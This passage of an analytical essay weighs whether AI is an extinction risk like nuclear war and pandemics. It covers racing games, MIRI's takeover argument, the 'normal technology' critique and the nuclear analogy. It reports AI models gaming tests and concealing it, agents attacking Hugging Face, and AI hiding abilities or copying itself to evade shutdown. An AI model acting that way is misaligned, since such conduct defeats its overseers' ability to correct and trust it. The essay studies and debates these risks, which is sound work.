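Suppose that a side racing alone has a probability x of killing everyone, itself included, and that death has a payoff of 0. The average payoff from racing alone is then 5(1 − x). At x = 20% this equals 4, the same as when both sides hold back. Above 20%, a side that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual racing also remains stable, because a side that expects its rival to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will.

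If p is the probability that the other side holds back, the expected value of holding back is 4p and the expected value of racing is 5(1 − x)p + (1 − p). Holding back is at least as good as racing when p is at least 1/(5x). A side therefore needs to be at least 80% confident that its rival will hold back if x is 25%, and at least 50% confident if x is 40%.

The calculation leaves the payoff from a two-sided race at 1, though two racers are presumably at least as likely to kill everyone as one. If a two-sided race also kills everyone with probability x, it pays only 1 − x, and the confidence needed at x = 40% falls to 37.5%. The calculation also treats extinction as no worse than losing the race. Somebody who scores extinction at −10 would hold back alongside a trusted rival once x passed about 7%. For somebody who would rather die than lose, that threshold would be above 20%.

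So what each side believes matters a great deal. Suppose one government puts x at 40% and its rival puts it at 10%. The rival expects 4.5 from racing alone, so it will race whatever the first government does. The first government can work this out, so it should race too, since 1 is better than 0. Both want to live and think the race could kill them, but one side's optimism is enough to start it. Johnson's view that nobody knows where AI is heading doesn't help, because it leaves each side to act on its own guess.

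I think “Don't kill each other” is most usefully read as a goal that works when both sides believe racing is likely to kill the racer, and each either trusts the other or can check what the other is doing. The two sides don't have to agree that existence is the highest virtue.

Repetition can also produce restraint, even when racing is not deadly. Suppose the rivals play the original game repeatedly, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. With these payoffs, mutual restraint is stable if there is at least a 25% chance of another round after every round, because cheating gains 1 point now but loses 3 in each later round. This is little reassurance if cheating once could win a permanent lead or kill everyone, since there would be no later rounds in which to punish it.

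### Scorpions, matches and cars

In 1953 Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. The columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (2026), notes that people often paired this image with the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks it may be too optimistic for AI. Rational players who meet repeatedly can reach a stable arrangement, as the superpowers did with deterrence, but he sees nothing stable about a technology that changes so much in a few months.

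Kluth prefers an image of Schelling's, in which two adversaries stand in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, because the fire would kill them both. But each can act provocatively, raising the risk of an accidental fire, in the hope that the other will give in first. Kluth connects this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses, and if neither does, they crash.

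Swapping the two numbers in the right-hand column of the earlier table turns the game into chicken. Giving way to a racing rival is now worth 1, and racing against one is worth 0, because the cars crash. Holding back is then worth 1 + 3p and racing is worth 5p, so racing is better whenever p is above 50%. A side that is 60% sure of its rival's restraint should therefore race in chicken, though it should hold back in the assurance game with x = 40%.

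Announcing a strong wish to survive reassures the other side in an assurance game, where each side will cooperate if it expects the other to. The same announcement can work against peace in a game of chicken, because the other side will expect the speaker to back down and so has a reason to hold out.

Whether chicken or the assurance game is the better model depends on the danger. In chicken, a driver who keeps going while the other swerves is unharmed, just as a country whose opponent backs down in a nuclear crisis wins and survives. Misaligned AI is different because a laboratory could lose control of its system even with no close rival. Kluth writes that the crash in an AI race could mean extinction. The assurance game fits better if one laboratory can cause that crash alone, while chicken fits better if the main danger is that laboratories cut corners because rivals are close behind.

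Kluth would like the United States and China to play Stag Hunt, the traditional story behind the assurance game. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but one who goes off alone gets only a rabbit and leaves the other with nothing. The stag stands for the benefits of AI, such as cures for diseases. Rivals can't just choose to play this game, because it requires them to value the stag more than whatever they could win by racing.

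### Where the slogan runs out

"Each other" implies people who could choose not to kill. The phrase fits a war, including one fought with engineered diseases, but not a laboratory accident or a virus that spreads from animals to people, where nobody meant any harm. Governments still have a common interest in stopping such outbreaks, but they cannot detect one or produce a vaccine just by promising restraint. Misaligned AI raises a further difficulty because, as Kluth points out, the scorpions and drivers all stood for human beings, while AI systems may become players themselves without any built-in instinct to avoid catastrophe.

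Not everyone shares the goal of human survival, and Bostrom's "easy nukes" example assumes this. If one person in a million would accept their own death to kill everyone else, there are about 8,000 such people, and only a few of them might be enough to cause an engineered pandemic.

Deterrence complicates the slogan even for states. A nuclear power tries to keep the peace by threatening to kill millions of people, and the threat works because those people want to live. A government that took "don't kill each other" as a promise never to retaliate would give up that threat and might make an attack more likely. If it treated the phrase only as an aim, it could keep its weapons and say they serve survival. Every nuclear power already says something like that, so the slogan would then change very little.

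People also risk death for other things they value. President Kennedy presumably wanted to live as much as anyone, but in 1962 he risked war by blockading Cuba rather than leave Soviet missiles there. Johnson replies that freedom has not always been sacred, and that people in the year 2500 will remember our time as the moment when humans put existence first. He expects an AI accident, perhaps a "Chernobyl moment", to persuade many people. That may happen, but an agreement made before then would have to work even though leaders still care about freedom and power.

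His best evidence that people will unite to survive is the early COVID-19 pandemic, when much of the world shut down within weeks. But he also describes how people then split into camps over masks, vaccines and shutdowns. They all still wanted to live, but they disagreed about how large the danger was and who should give up what to reduce it.

Rival powers would face the same dispute over who bears the burden. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 6 to one side and 2 to the other, perhaps because a freeze would preserve the first side's lead. Both do better than the 1 they would get from a race. But at x = 40%, racing alone is worth 3, so the side that gets 2 would break the agreement. It would accept those terms only if x were above 60%. Kluth sees something like this between the United States and China, because Beijing, while it is slightly behind, sees no way to ease off without losing.

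The Bankless hosts raised a version of this problem when they asked Johnson what would happen if rulers such as Vladimir Putin never died, or if Warren Buffett's fortune compounded for thousands of years. He called it an easy "societal engineering problem" that term limits, revolts and periodic taxes on wealth could deal with. The hosts objected that such problems are the hardest of all, and the kind that cause wars. Johnson answered that survival comes first because only the living can solve the rest. But if one rival refuses to stop racing because of how power would be divided, the rivals can't postpone that question until they are safe.

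## The case that AI is the greatest of the three dangers

Disputes about who gains from a truce would matter much less if nobody could win the race to superintelligence, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, and Soares is its president. They signed the 2023 statement, although they think AI is far more dangerous than pandemics or nuclear war. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that sufficiently capable AI will develop goals that conflict with ours, and that people would lose the conflict.

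According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act soon. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares objected to the word "risk", saying that people in a car heading for a cliff do not discuss "gravity risk". He also called superintelligence more lethal than a nuclear exchange.

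The argument has five steps. Two are about what AI could do (capability) and three about what it would aim at (motive):

1. Developers can build AI that far exceeds people. (capability)
2. Such a system will pursue its goals persistently. (motive)
3. Training will not reliably give it the goals its makers intended. (motive)
4. Almost any other goals will give it a reason to take what people need to live, or to get rid of them. (motive)
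5. It will succeed, because nobody will stop it or correct the mistake in time. (capability)

The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise distinguish whether AI would seek power from whether it would obtain it. Extinction by this route requires both. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, gets about 17% overall. To get 90% overall, they would have to give each step about 98%.

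### AI beyond human level

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at human level. Within a year, AI went from never beating even the weakest professional players of the board game Go to never losing to the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power is easier than evolving a larger brain.

Unlike a warhead, AI can help build its successor. It already speeds up the programming that goes into new AI, so each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Soares finds runaway self-improvement plausible but says his argument needs only a system that thinks faster and better than people.

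In the same interview, Soares said that AI still could not do the harder kinds of mathematical reasoning, and he was inclined to think the field needed another technical insight. Less than a year later, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, by the economist Smith (2026), listed AI's solution of a famous open problem in mathematics among the possible reasons for a surge of public alarm. Recent evidence supports this step better than any of the others, although proving theorems is very different from outmanoeuvring governments.

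### Goals that nobody chose

MIRI illustrates goal-directed behaviour with the chess program Stockfish, which needs no feelings about winning to keep finding ways towards checkmate, whatever its opponent does. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long, difficult projects must behave like this, because such projects keep running into obstacles. Attempts to switch the system off or change its goals would then be obstacles too. One objection is that people often decide they have done enough. Soares answers that they then move on to something else they want, and that companies have no interest in selling lazy AI.

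The third step is the hardest to settle. Engineers create a modern AI system by running a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell the system's goals from those numbers. Soares compares this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who had many surviving children. It gave people a taste for sugar and fat that once led them to eat well, but people later used technology to invent junk food and birth control.

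On this view, good behaviour in training is weak evidence that an AI system cares about people, because a system with other aims that happened to overlap with theirs would behave much the same way. Soares therefore looks at cases where models behave badly. He told Clearer Thinking about a Claude model that cheated on programming tasks by rewriting the tests. When users objected, it apologised, then did the same thing again and hid it better.

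Such cases, along with the incidents of 2026, show that training does not fix a system's aims exactly, but they do not show how far a superintelligence's aims would be from human ones. Soares also treats helpfulness as neutral evidence and misbehaviour as confirmation, which makes it hard for good results to count against his view. He answers that a would-be dictator who governs a village well for a week, while everyone watches, has not shown what he would do with an army. That is a fair point about weak tests, but the claim about superintelligence still rests on theory and on the comparison with evolution.

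The comparison is imperfect, because developers can look at a system's behaviour and retrain it before release. Soares thinks retraining usually replaces one set of odd drives with another. He says that when Elon Musk's company tried to make its chatbot Grok less "woke", Grok began calling itself MechaHitler.

### Why there might be no survivors

Someone on a remote island may escape both nuclear explosions and viruses, but a hostile superintelligence could search for survivors. It would have a reason to, since, as MIRI points out, people left alive might build a second superintelligence with different goals.

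A superintelligence would not have to be hostile to people to drive them extinct, as in Bostrom's story of the solar system turned into a computer. Soares compares the victims to ants that die when a skyscraper is built over them. MIRI expects a superintelligence to build ever more computers and machinery, using land, sunlight and water that people need. Waste and heat from this rapid growth could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

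Some optimists reply that AI would gain more by trading with people. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can benefit from trade with someone weaker. But the weaker side may not earn enough to live on. If feeding one person takes land on which machines could produce ten units of goods, and the person's work produces one, the AI loses nine units by keeping the person alive. MIRI gives the example of horses, which people stopped keeping for work once they had cars.

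Perhaps AI would care about people a little, having learned from so much human writing. Soares doubts that a little care would help, because people who valued some things about wolves ended up breeding dogs. AI might also bargain with people, since fighting usually harms both sides, but a bargain would protect people only while they could still harm the AI.

No experiment directly tests this step. It follows fairly naturally if the system's goals are open-ended, so that more resources always help achieve them. A system with limited goals, or with a firm enough rule against killing, might leave people room to live.

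### Whether it could win

Intelligence does not give unlimited power, and the cleverest people rarely rule countries. In reply to this objection, MIRI imagines AI as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than normal. They would get through about two hundred years of thought every week, though MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down.

Physical testing would limit how much faster thinking speeds up research. Suppose thinking takes 90% of the time in ordinary research and physical testing takes 10%. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster would then do research only about ten times faster, so a week would bring ten weeks of progress instead of the two centuries possible without testing. MIRI expects fast thinkers to plan more and test less, as designers of space probes do. If that cut testing time by nine tenths, a week would bring about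 two years of progress, and within a year the AI would be roughly a century ahead.

A superintelligence would still need physical means to threaten human survival. MIRI compares a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century, but unlike a modern army, a new superintelligence would have to acquire its weapons first. MIRI argues that people will give it access, because they build AI to act in the world. The system could make itself indispensable and hide its abilities until it was ready.

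Soares doubts that people could just unplug an AI system. He would like every data centre to have an off switch, but he thinks a capable system would foresee the switch being used and copy itself elsewhere first.

A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven and says Yudkowsky and Soares leave open who would win a conflict between humans and AI. The claim that AI would win does remain theoretical. Stockfish beats every human at chess when both sides start with the same pieces, but even a much better player can lose after giving up enough of them. An AI's chances would likewise depend on how much power people had already handed over to it, which is a question about economics and politics as well as intelligence.

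### Recovery and warning

Most wars and plagues leave survivors who can rebuild and learn. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that humanity could probably survive the disasters people might cause with AI, including cyberattacks and new biological weapons, but not a system able to disempower everyone permanently. Such a system differs less from the worst nuclear wars and engineered pandemics, which might also leave nobody able to rebuild.

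A government that builds warheads still controls them, as Aaron Scher of MIRI noted in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Nuclear weapons give a state an advantage over its opponents, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else.

Smaller accidents may not give the warning that many people hope will prevent an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on their book's website, that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so early failures may look minor. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers could trace the probable cause because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers cannot trace failures this way, so they retrain the system until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

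People may also ignore a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares note that governments did not agree to ban the riskiest virus research, even though COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory. The forum post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that there may never be a warning that produces an adequate response. Another post, *Preparing for a warning shot*, gives the objectors some support. It argues that the old assumption that disaster would come without warning looks weaker now that AI's abilities have turned out to be so uneven.

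Events in 2026 also partly support the objectors. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited the attack in September when he called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed with him, as Smith recounts. That is a stronger reaction than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares had described a year earlier. But the three company heads backed a slower pace, not a halt, and VOA reported in November that President Trump still opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. The agents were also too weak to take over, so we can't tell from the attack whether a stronger system would give itself away.

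### The warnings of September 2026

Amodei's appeal came days after one of his researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous.

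Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. (Scripps News' *Gambling with our lives* misreported his figure as under 10%.) LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also backed Coxon, speaking for himself. In November, Alexandr Wang, the AI chief at Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 statement, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are.

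Coxon, Hubinger and Marks have first-hand knowledge of current training methods, so they are well placed to judge the third step. They have no such knowledge of how a superintelligence would fare against the world's governments. Coxon and Hubinger both say current models cannot cause extinction.

Hubinger's figure is a long way from MIRI's 90%, but it still means an expected loss of more than 800 million lives.

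### What would come first

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, stopping superintelligence comes before everything else. MIRI wants a worldwide ban until scientists agree that they can build it safely. Governments would start by creating an "off switch": they would track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to monitored sites so that they could shut it down. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would let people keep using today's AI. Soares would not accept even a careful joint project by the leading countries, because he expects its first theory to contain mistakes and thinks nobody would get a second try. Coxon has suggested a milder measure, a temporary ban on making models more capable.

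The other two dangers would come second, because removing the largest danger lowers the total risk most. If AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone and the other two together have an independent 10% chance, eliminating the other two lowers the total only from 91% to 90%. At Hubinger's 10% for AI, eliminating the danger from AI would lower the total by the same amount as eliminating the other two, unless the other two together have less than a 10% chance of killing everyone. The ranking therefore depends as much on how likely the other two are to kill everyone as on the argument about AI.

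Treating the dangers together could make it harder to halt AI development. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines a terrorist using AI to cause a devastating pandemic. After such an attack, AI laboratories might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. A halt could help with the other dangers too, since Scher and colleagues expect it to limit misuse.

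Yudkowsky and Soares think governments would keep to a ban out of fear for their own lives if they understood the threat. The game in the previous section gives this some support. A government that sees a 5% chance that racing will kill everyone would still race. But if it puts that chance at 95%, whether one side races or both do, it should hold back even if it is only 2% sure that its rival will hold back too.

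Another page of the book's website, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, proposes military force as a last resort against any governments that remain unconvinced, even at the risk of war. Using force against a nuclear-armed state would risk nuclear war to prevent an AI catastrophe, and anyone who ranks AI as the greatest danger has to decide how much of that risk to accept.

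## The case that AI does not belong on the list

Risking nuclear war to stop AI would be reckless if AI could not end civilisation, and some people who know the technology well think it almost certainly won't. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures on AI at Stanford, has argued that something like human-level AI may already exist. But in Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, recorded after the Hugging Face attack, he called extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people know mainly from films. He thought it about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow, but considered biological warfare, and possibly nuclear war, real existential risks.

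Other critics worry more about the effects of listing AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics. They think it makes governments copy nuclear policies that do not suit software, or that it helps AI companies and officials who want more power.

### What counts as evidence

Nuclear weapons destroyed two cities in 1945, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. AI has caused no comparable disaster. The case that it could cause human extinction rests on arguments about future systems and on incidents that did limited harm.

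Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this objection most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so they expect it to transform society. Five months later, they clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

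"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. Unless someone intervened, the true chance was either 0 or 100%, and further measurements settled which. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more measurement is unlikely to settle the matter, because it depends on events that have not happened yet.

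The distinction is useful, but it does not show that a speculative risk is small. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, that extinction is 90% likely if they are, and that there is no risk if they are wrong. That person should put the risk of extinction at 9%, which is as bad as any other 9% risk. The difference is that research could move this estimate to 0% or 90%, which makes the research valuable. It helps only if the answer comes before the dangerous system does, which is a reason to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects much faster progress, also rejects treating speculative risks as a separate, low-priority class.

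Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that probabilities of AI disaster have no sound basis. A car insurer can count past accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but AI forecasters can do neither. This is true, but it is nearly as true of a war in which both sides use nuclear weapons, which has never happened. Past bombings and plagues show that nuclear weapons and pandemics can kill huge numbers of people, but not that they can kill everyone. The evidence on whether nuclear war could cause extinction comes mostly from models of soot and climate, and the evidence on engineered pandemics is largely argument too. The objection is therefore much stronger if the list is about global catastrophe than if it is about extinction.

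Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that the argument about AI becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity", since AI might design a vaccine against every dangerous virus. But a technology that reduces one danger can still be dangerous itself.

### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of an AI method, the products that companies make with it, and diffusion, the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. They expect diffusion to take decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around it. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, but so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is too old to describe AI use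 in 2026.

AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about fifty uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors had already concluded.

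This argument is more about jobs and economic growth than safety. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that gradual adoption protects people from misalignment. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. But gradual adoption can't protect people from a system that does harm before customers can decide whether to use it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were internal models in a test, and OpenAI had not released them.

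*AI is not normal technology*, another reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is normal. People who expect an explosion in AI's abilities could also expect a slow start.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep growing indefinitely, but they deny that this must give AI power, meaning the ability to change its environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the climate because they have better tools. They see AI as one of those tools, so they argue that it should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working unaided.

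Speed gives machines a decisive advantage in chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it does so in few real-world tasks. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They do not think an experiment on persuading people to give a small bonus to charity tests the second prediction, because people often give to charity anyway. If AI clearly beat trained people at either task, that would be strong evidence against their view.

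According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who fear superintelligence assume that it will gain power and so try to make its goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power. Each system would get only the access its task requires, people would monitor it, and automatic cut-offs would stop it if it crossed a limit. The two also expect companies to want such controls, since AI that nobody can control makes too many mistakes to be worth buying.

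The best reply is that people may hand over the power themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, although they expect the risks to hold companies back. In July OpenAI, one of the world's leading laboratories, gave its agents hacking tools without monitoring them or securing the environment properly, even though these ordinary controls might well have worked.

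In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called his own framework correct "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He added that he was not very worried about this. In September, responding to an Anthropic chart showing how much of its research AI was doing, he argued that handing tasks to AI does not automate a whole research process, and that automating the process need not make progress faster. He expected people to still do the vague but essential work between tasks, and he wants to keep it that way because this is how people stay in control. He suggested regulating fully automated self-improvement, which could end that control.

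That brings Narayanan closer to MIRI than the phrase "normal technology" suggests, though they still disagree about how near such a system is. He also doubts that self-improvement would produce a superintelligence, because he thinks the remaining obstacles are outside the laboratory and that faster thinking would not remove them.

### Resilience instead of restriction

A government that wants to prevent AI disasters can restrict who has powerful AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation, or make society better at withstanding harm, which they call resilience. They prefer resilience. Resilience measures include checking orders for synthetic biology products, paying people who find software flaws, and helping hospitals and power companies use AI to test their own defences. Most of these would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

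Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on AI are a single barrier against attackers. They say freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay attackers only briefly. A single barrier that stops 90% of attempts lets through one in ten, but if it breaks down, every attempt succeeds. Four independent checks that each stop half of all attempts let through one in sixteen, or one in eight if one check breaks down completely.

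The calculation changes if the attacker is a superintelligence, because the four checks would no longer be independent. A system able to get past one might get past all of them in the same way. Resilience also includes the ability to recover, which is impossible after extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course. They also admit that the American government has been bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

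### How well the nuclear analogy holds up

Much of the fear of AI is expressed in language taken from nuclear weapons, as are many proposed policies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language articles and reports that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations, and those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. These rules favour writers who find the comparison useful, so we can't treat the number of works as evidence that it is sound.

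Hatz sorts the comparisons into four groups.

| Nuclear precedent | What it offers | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Early attempts to control the bomb | Governments seriously considered radical plans after a shock | The plan to put nuclear technology under international control failed, partly because Moscow thought it would preserve American dominance |
| Deterrence and arms races | A precise vocabulary for rivalry between states | AI as a whole is not a weapon, so scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" |
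| Treaties and international inspection | Experience in setting standards and checking compliance | Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and governments disagree about the danger |
| Safety rules for nuclear power | Methods for assessing risk, reporting accidents and assigning liability | AI models are opaque, and private companies control much of the information |

The last group is the most optimistic. The most contested idea is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Hatz mainly concludes that the analogy can be useful without being close, because it also helps to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good defence of scholars who study the differences, but a minister who hears that AI is "like nuclear weapons" may not consider them.

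Four differences matter most:

- A nuclear weapon has one use, while AI has thousands. A ban on warheads deprives nobody of medicine or software, but a ban on advanced AI might.
- States ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI, so governments that sign a treaty must also control firms.
- A bomb requires scarce uranium or plutonium, but anyone who obtains the file containing a trained model can copy it. The scarce ingredient in AI is advanced chips.
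- The destruction of Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do. AI has produced no such event, and experts still dispute the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who leave military AI out of their analysis, think AI is more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not reactors, because a country that builds unsafe reactors mostly harms itself. They expect the harm from unsafe uses of AI to be mostly local too. But fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders, and a misaligned superintelligence would not stay in the country that built it. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary accidents, but it depends on assuming that the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear won't happen.

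Pandemics also differ from nuclear weapons in almost every respect, but hardly anyone sees that as a reason to drop pandemics from the list. The 2023 statement compared the three risks as priorities, not in how they work. The differences are good reasons not to copy nuclear treaties, but they do not show whether AI could kill everyone.

### Present harms and company interests

In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, with two co-authors, criticised the open letter that called for a six-month pause. They argued that talk of imaginary digital minds distracts from what companies are already doing with AI: exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power.

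Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the idea that fear of extinction makes readers worry less about other things. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a legislature has limited time and a hearing on extinction may replace one on surveillance.

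Narayanan and Kapoor share some of Gebru and Bender's priorities. If AI is normal technology, they write, then inequality, job losses, discrimination and the concentration of power matter far more than takeover by machines. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Watters (2026), a critic of the industry, rejected the "normal technology" label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education.

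The charge that grouping AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics flatters AI companies has become sharper since the Hugging Face attack. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made it in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). She argued that OpenAI trained its agents to hack and to cooperate, then failed to take basic precautions. In her view, saying that the agents "went rogue" excuses the company and advertises its product as unstoppable. She added that OpenAI was now offering its models as protection against a threat it had helped create.

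Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models and investigated the attack, by contrast thought it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Khlaaf objected that METR had not received the system logs and had guessed at the agents' intentions. Khlaaf may be right about the missing evidence and OpenAI's negligence, but negligence does not make a system harmless. She herself says that badly built AI could run out of control with catastrophic results, as the Chernobyl reactor did, without being intelligent.

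She also said she had never seen AI companies or safety groups propose regulation as strict as that for nuclear power. This is too sweeping. MIRI wants a worldwide ban, and Hatz cites a 2023 proposal by OpenAI's leaders for an international body like the IAEA, although a company gives up little by proposing an agency that does not exist.

Warnings of extinction can also hurt the firms that make them. When Alexandr Wang of Meta warned in November about losing control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Even so, we should discount claims from people who stand to gain from them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that AI cannot be treated as normal technology if it advances as much as he expects, and his company profits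 if customers believe him. Clark may still be right, and Yudkowsky and Soares reached a more alarming conclusion with no AI model to sell.

### Emergency powers and secrecy

Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments will use the danger to justify extraordinary powers. They worry about measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, apply to toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, or bypass the legislature. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they think it needs.

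Kapoor and Narayanan take their examples from earlier scares. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered people who knowingly helped a crime. The American government also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan expect other powerful digital technologies to follow AI, so emergency powers could become permanent.

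Secrecy has a poor record too. Hatz cites Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy damages decisions inside organisations and trust between rivals. A secret AI programme might therefore leak and make cooperation harder.

These examples show that governments sometimes overreact, but encryption could never have killed everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan's own standard allows extraordinary measures if the justification is strong enough, and they warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced to take them.

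### If the danger proved large

If new evidence convinced nearly everyone that AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction within a decade, nobody could call the risk made up or leave AI off the list because it had not yet killed millions. Slow diffusion of AI would still matter for jobs, but not much for survival. Resilience would still be worth funding because it would help against hackers and terrorists, but it could not be the main defence against a misaligned superintelligence.

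If AI did threaten human survival, the harms that Gebru and Bender describe would be just as bad, but it would be hard to argue that they should come first. Khlaaf's distrust of the companies would be even more justified, because a firm whose product might kill everyone should not choose its own inspectors. The differences between AI and nuclear weapons would also matter more, since frightened governments might copy a nuclear treaty that could not work for AI.

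The objection about emergency powers would also apply in a real emergency, because governments would have a better excuse to take such powers and keep them afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of these powers to say in advance where they would stop, including whether they would let governments ban open models, require approval for every new release or prevent AI researchers from moving abroad.

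## The case for pressing ahead with AI

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic limits on AI partly because they expect its power to grow gradually. Other opponents of a slowdown want AI soon because they expect it to become enormously powerful. Some argue that AI could protect people from nuclear war and pandemics, so each year of delay leaves everyone exposed for another year. Others argue that if a careful country slows down, a careless or hostile one will overtake it.

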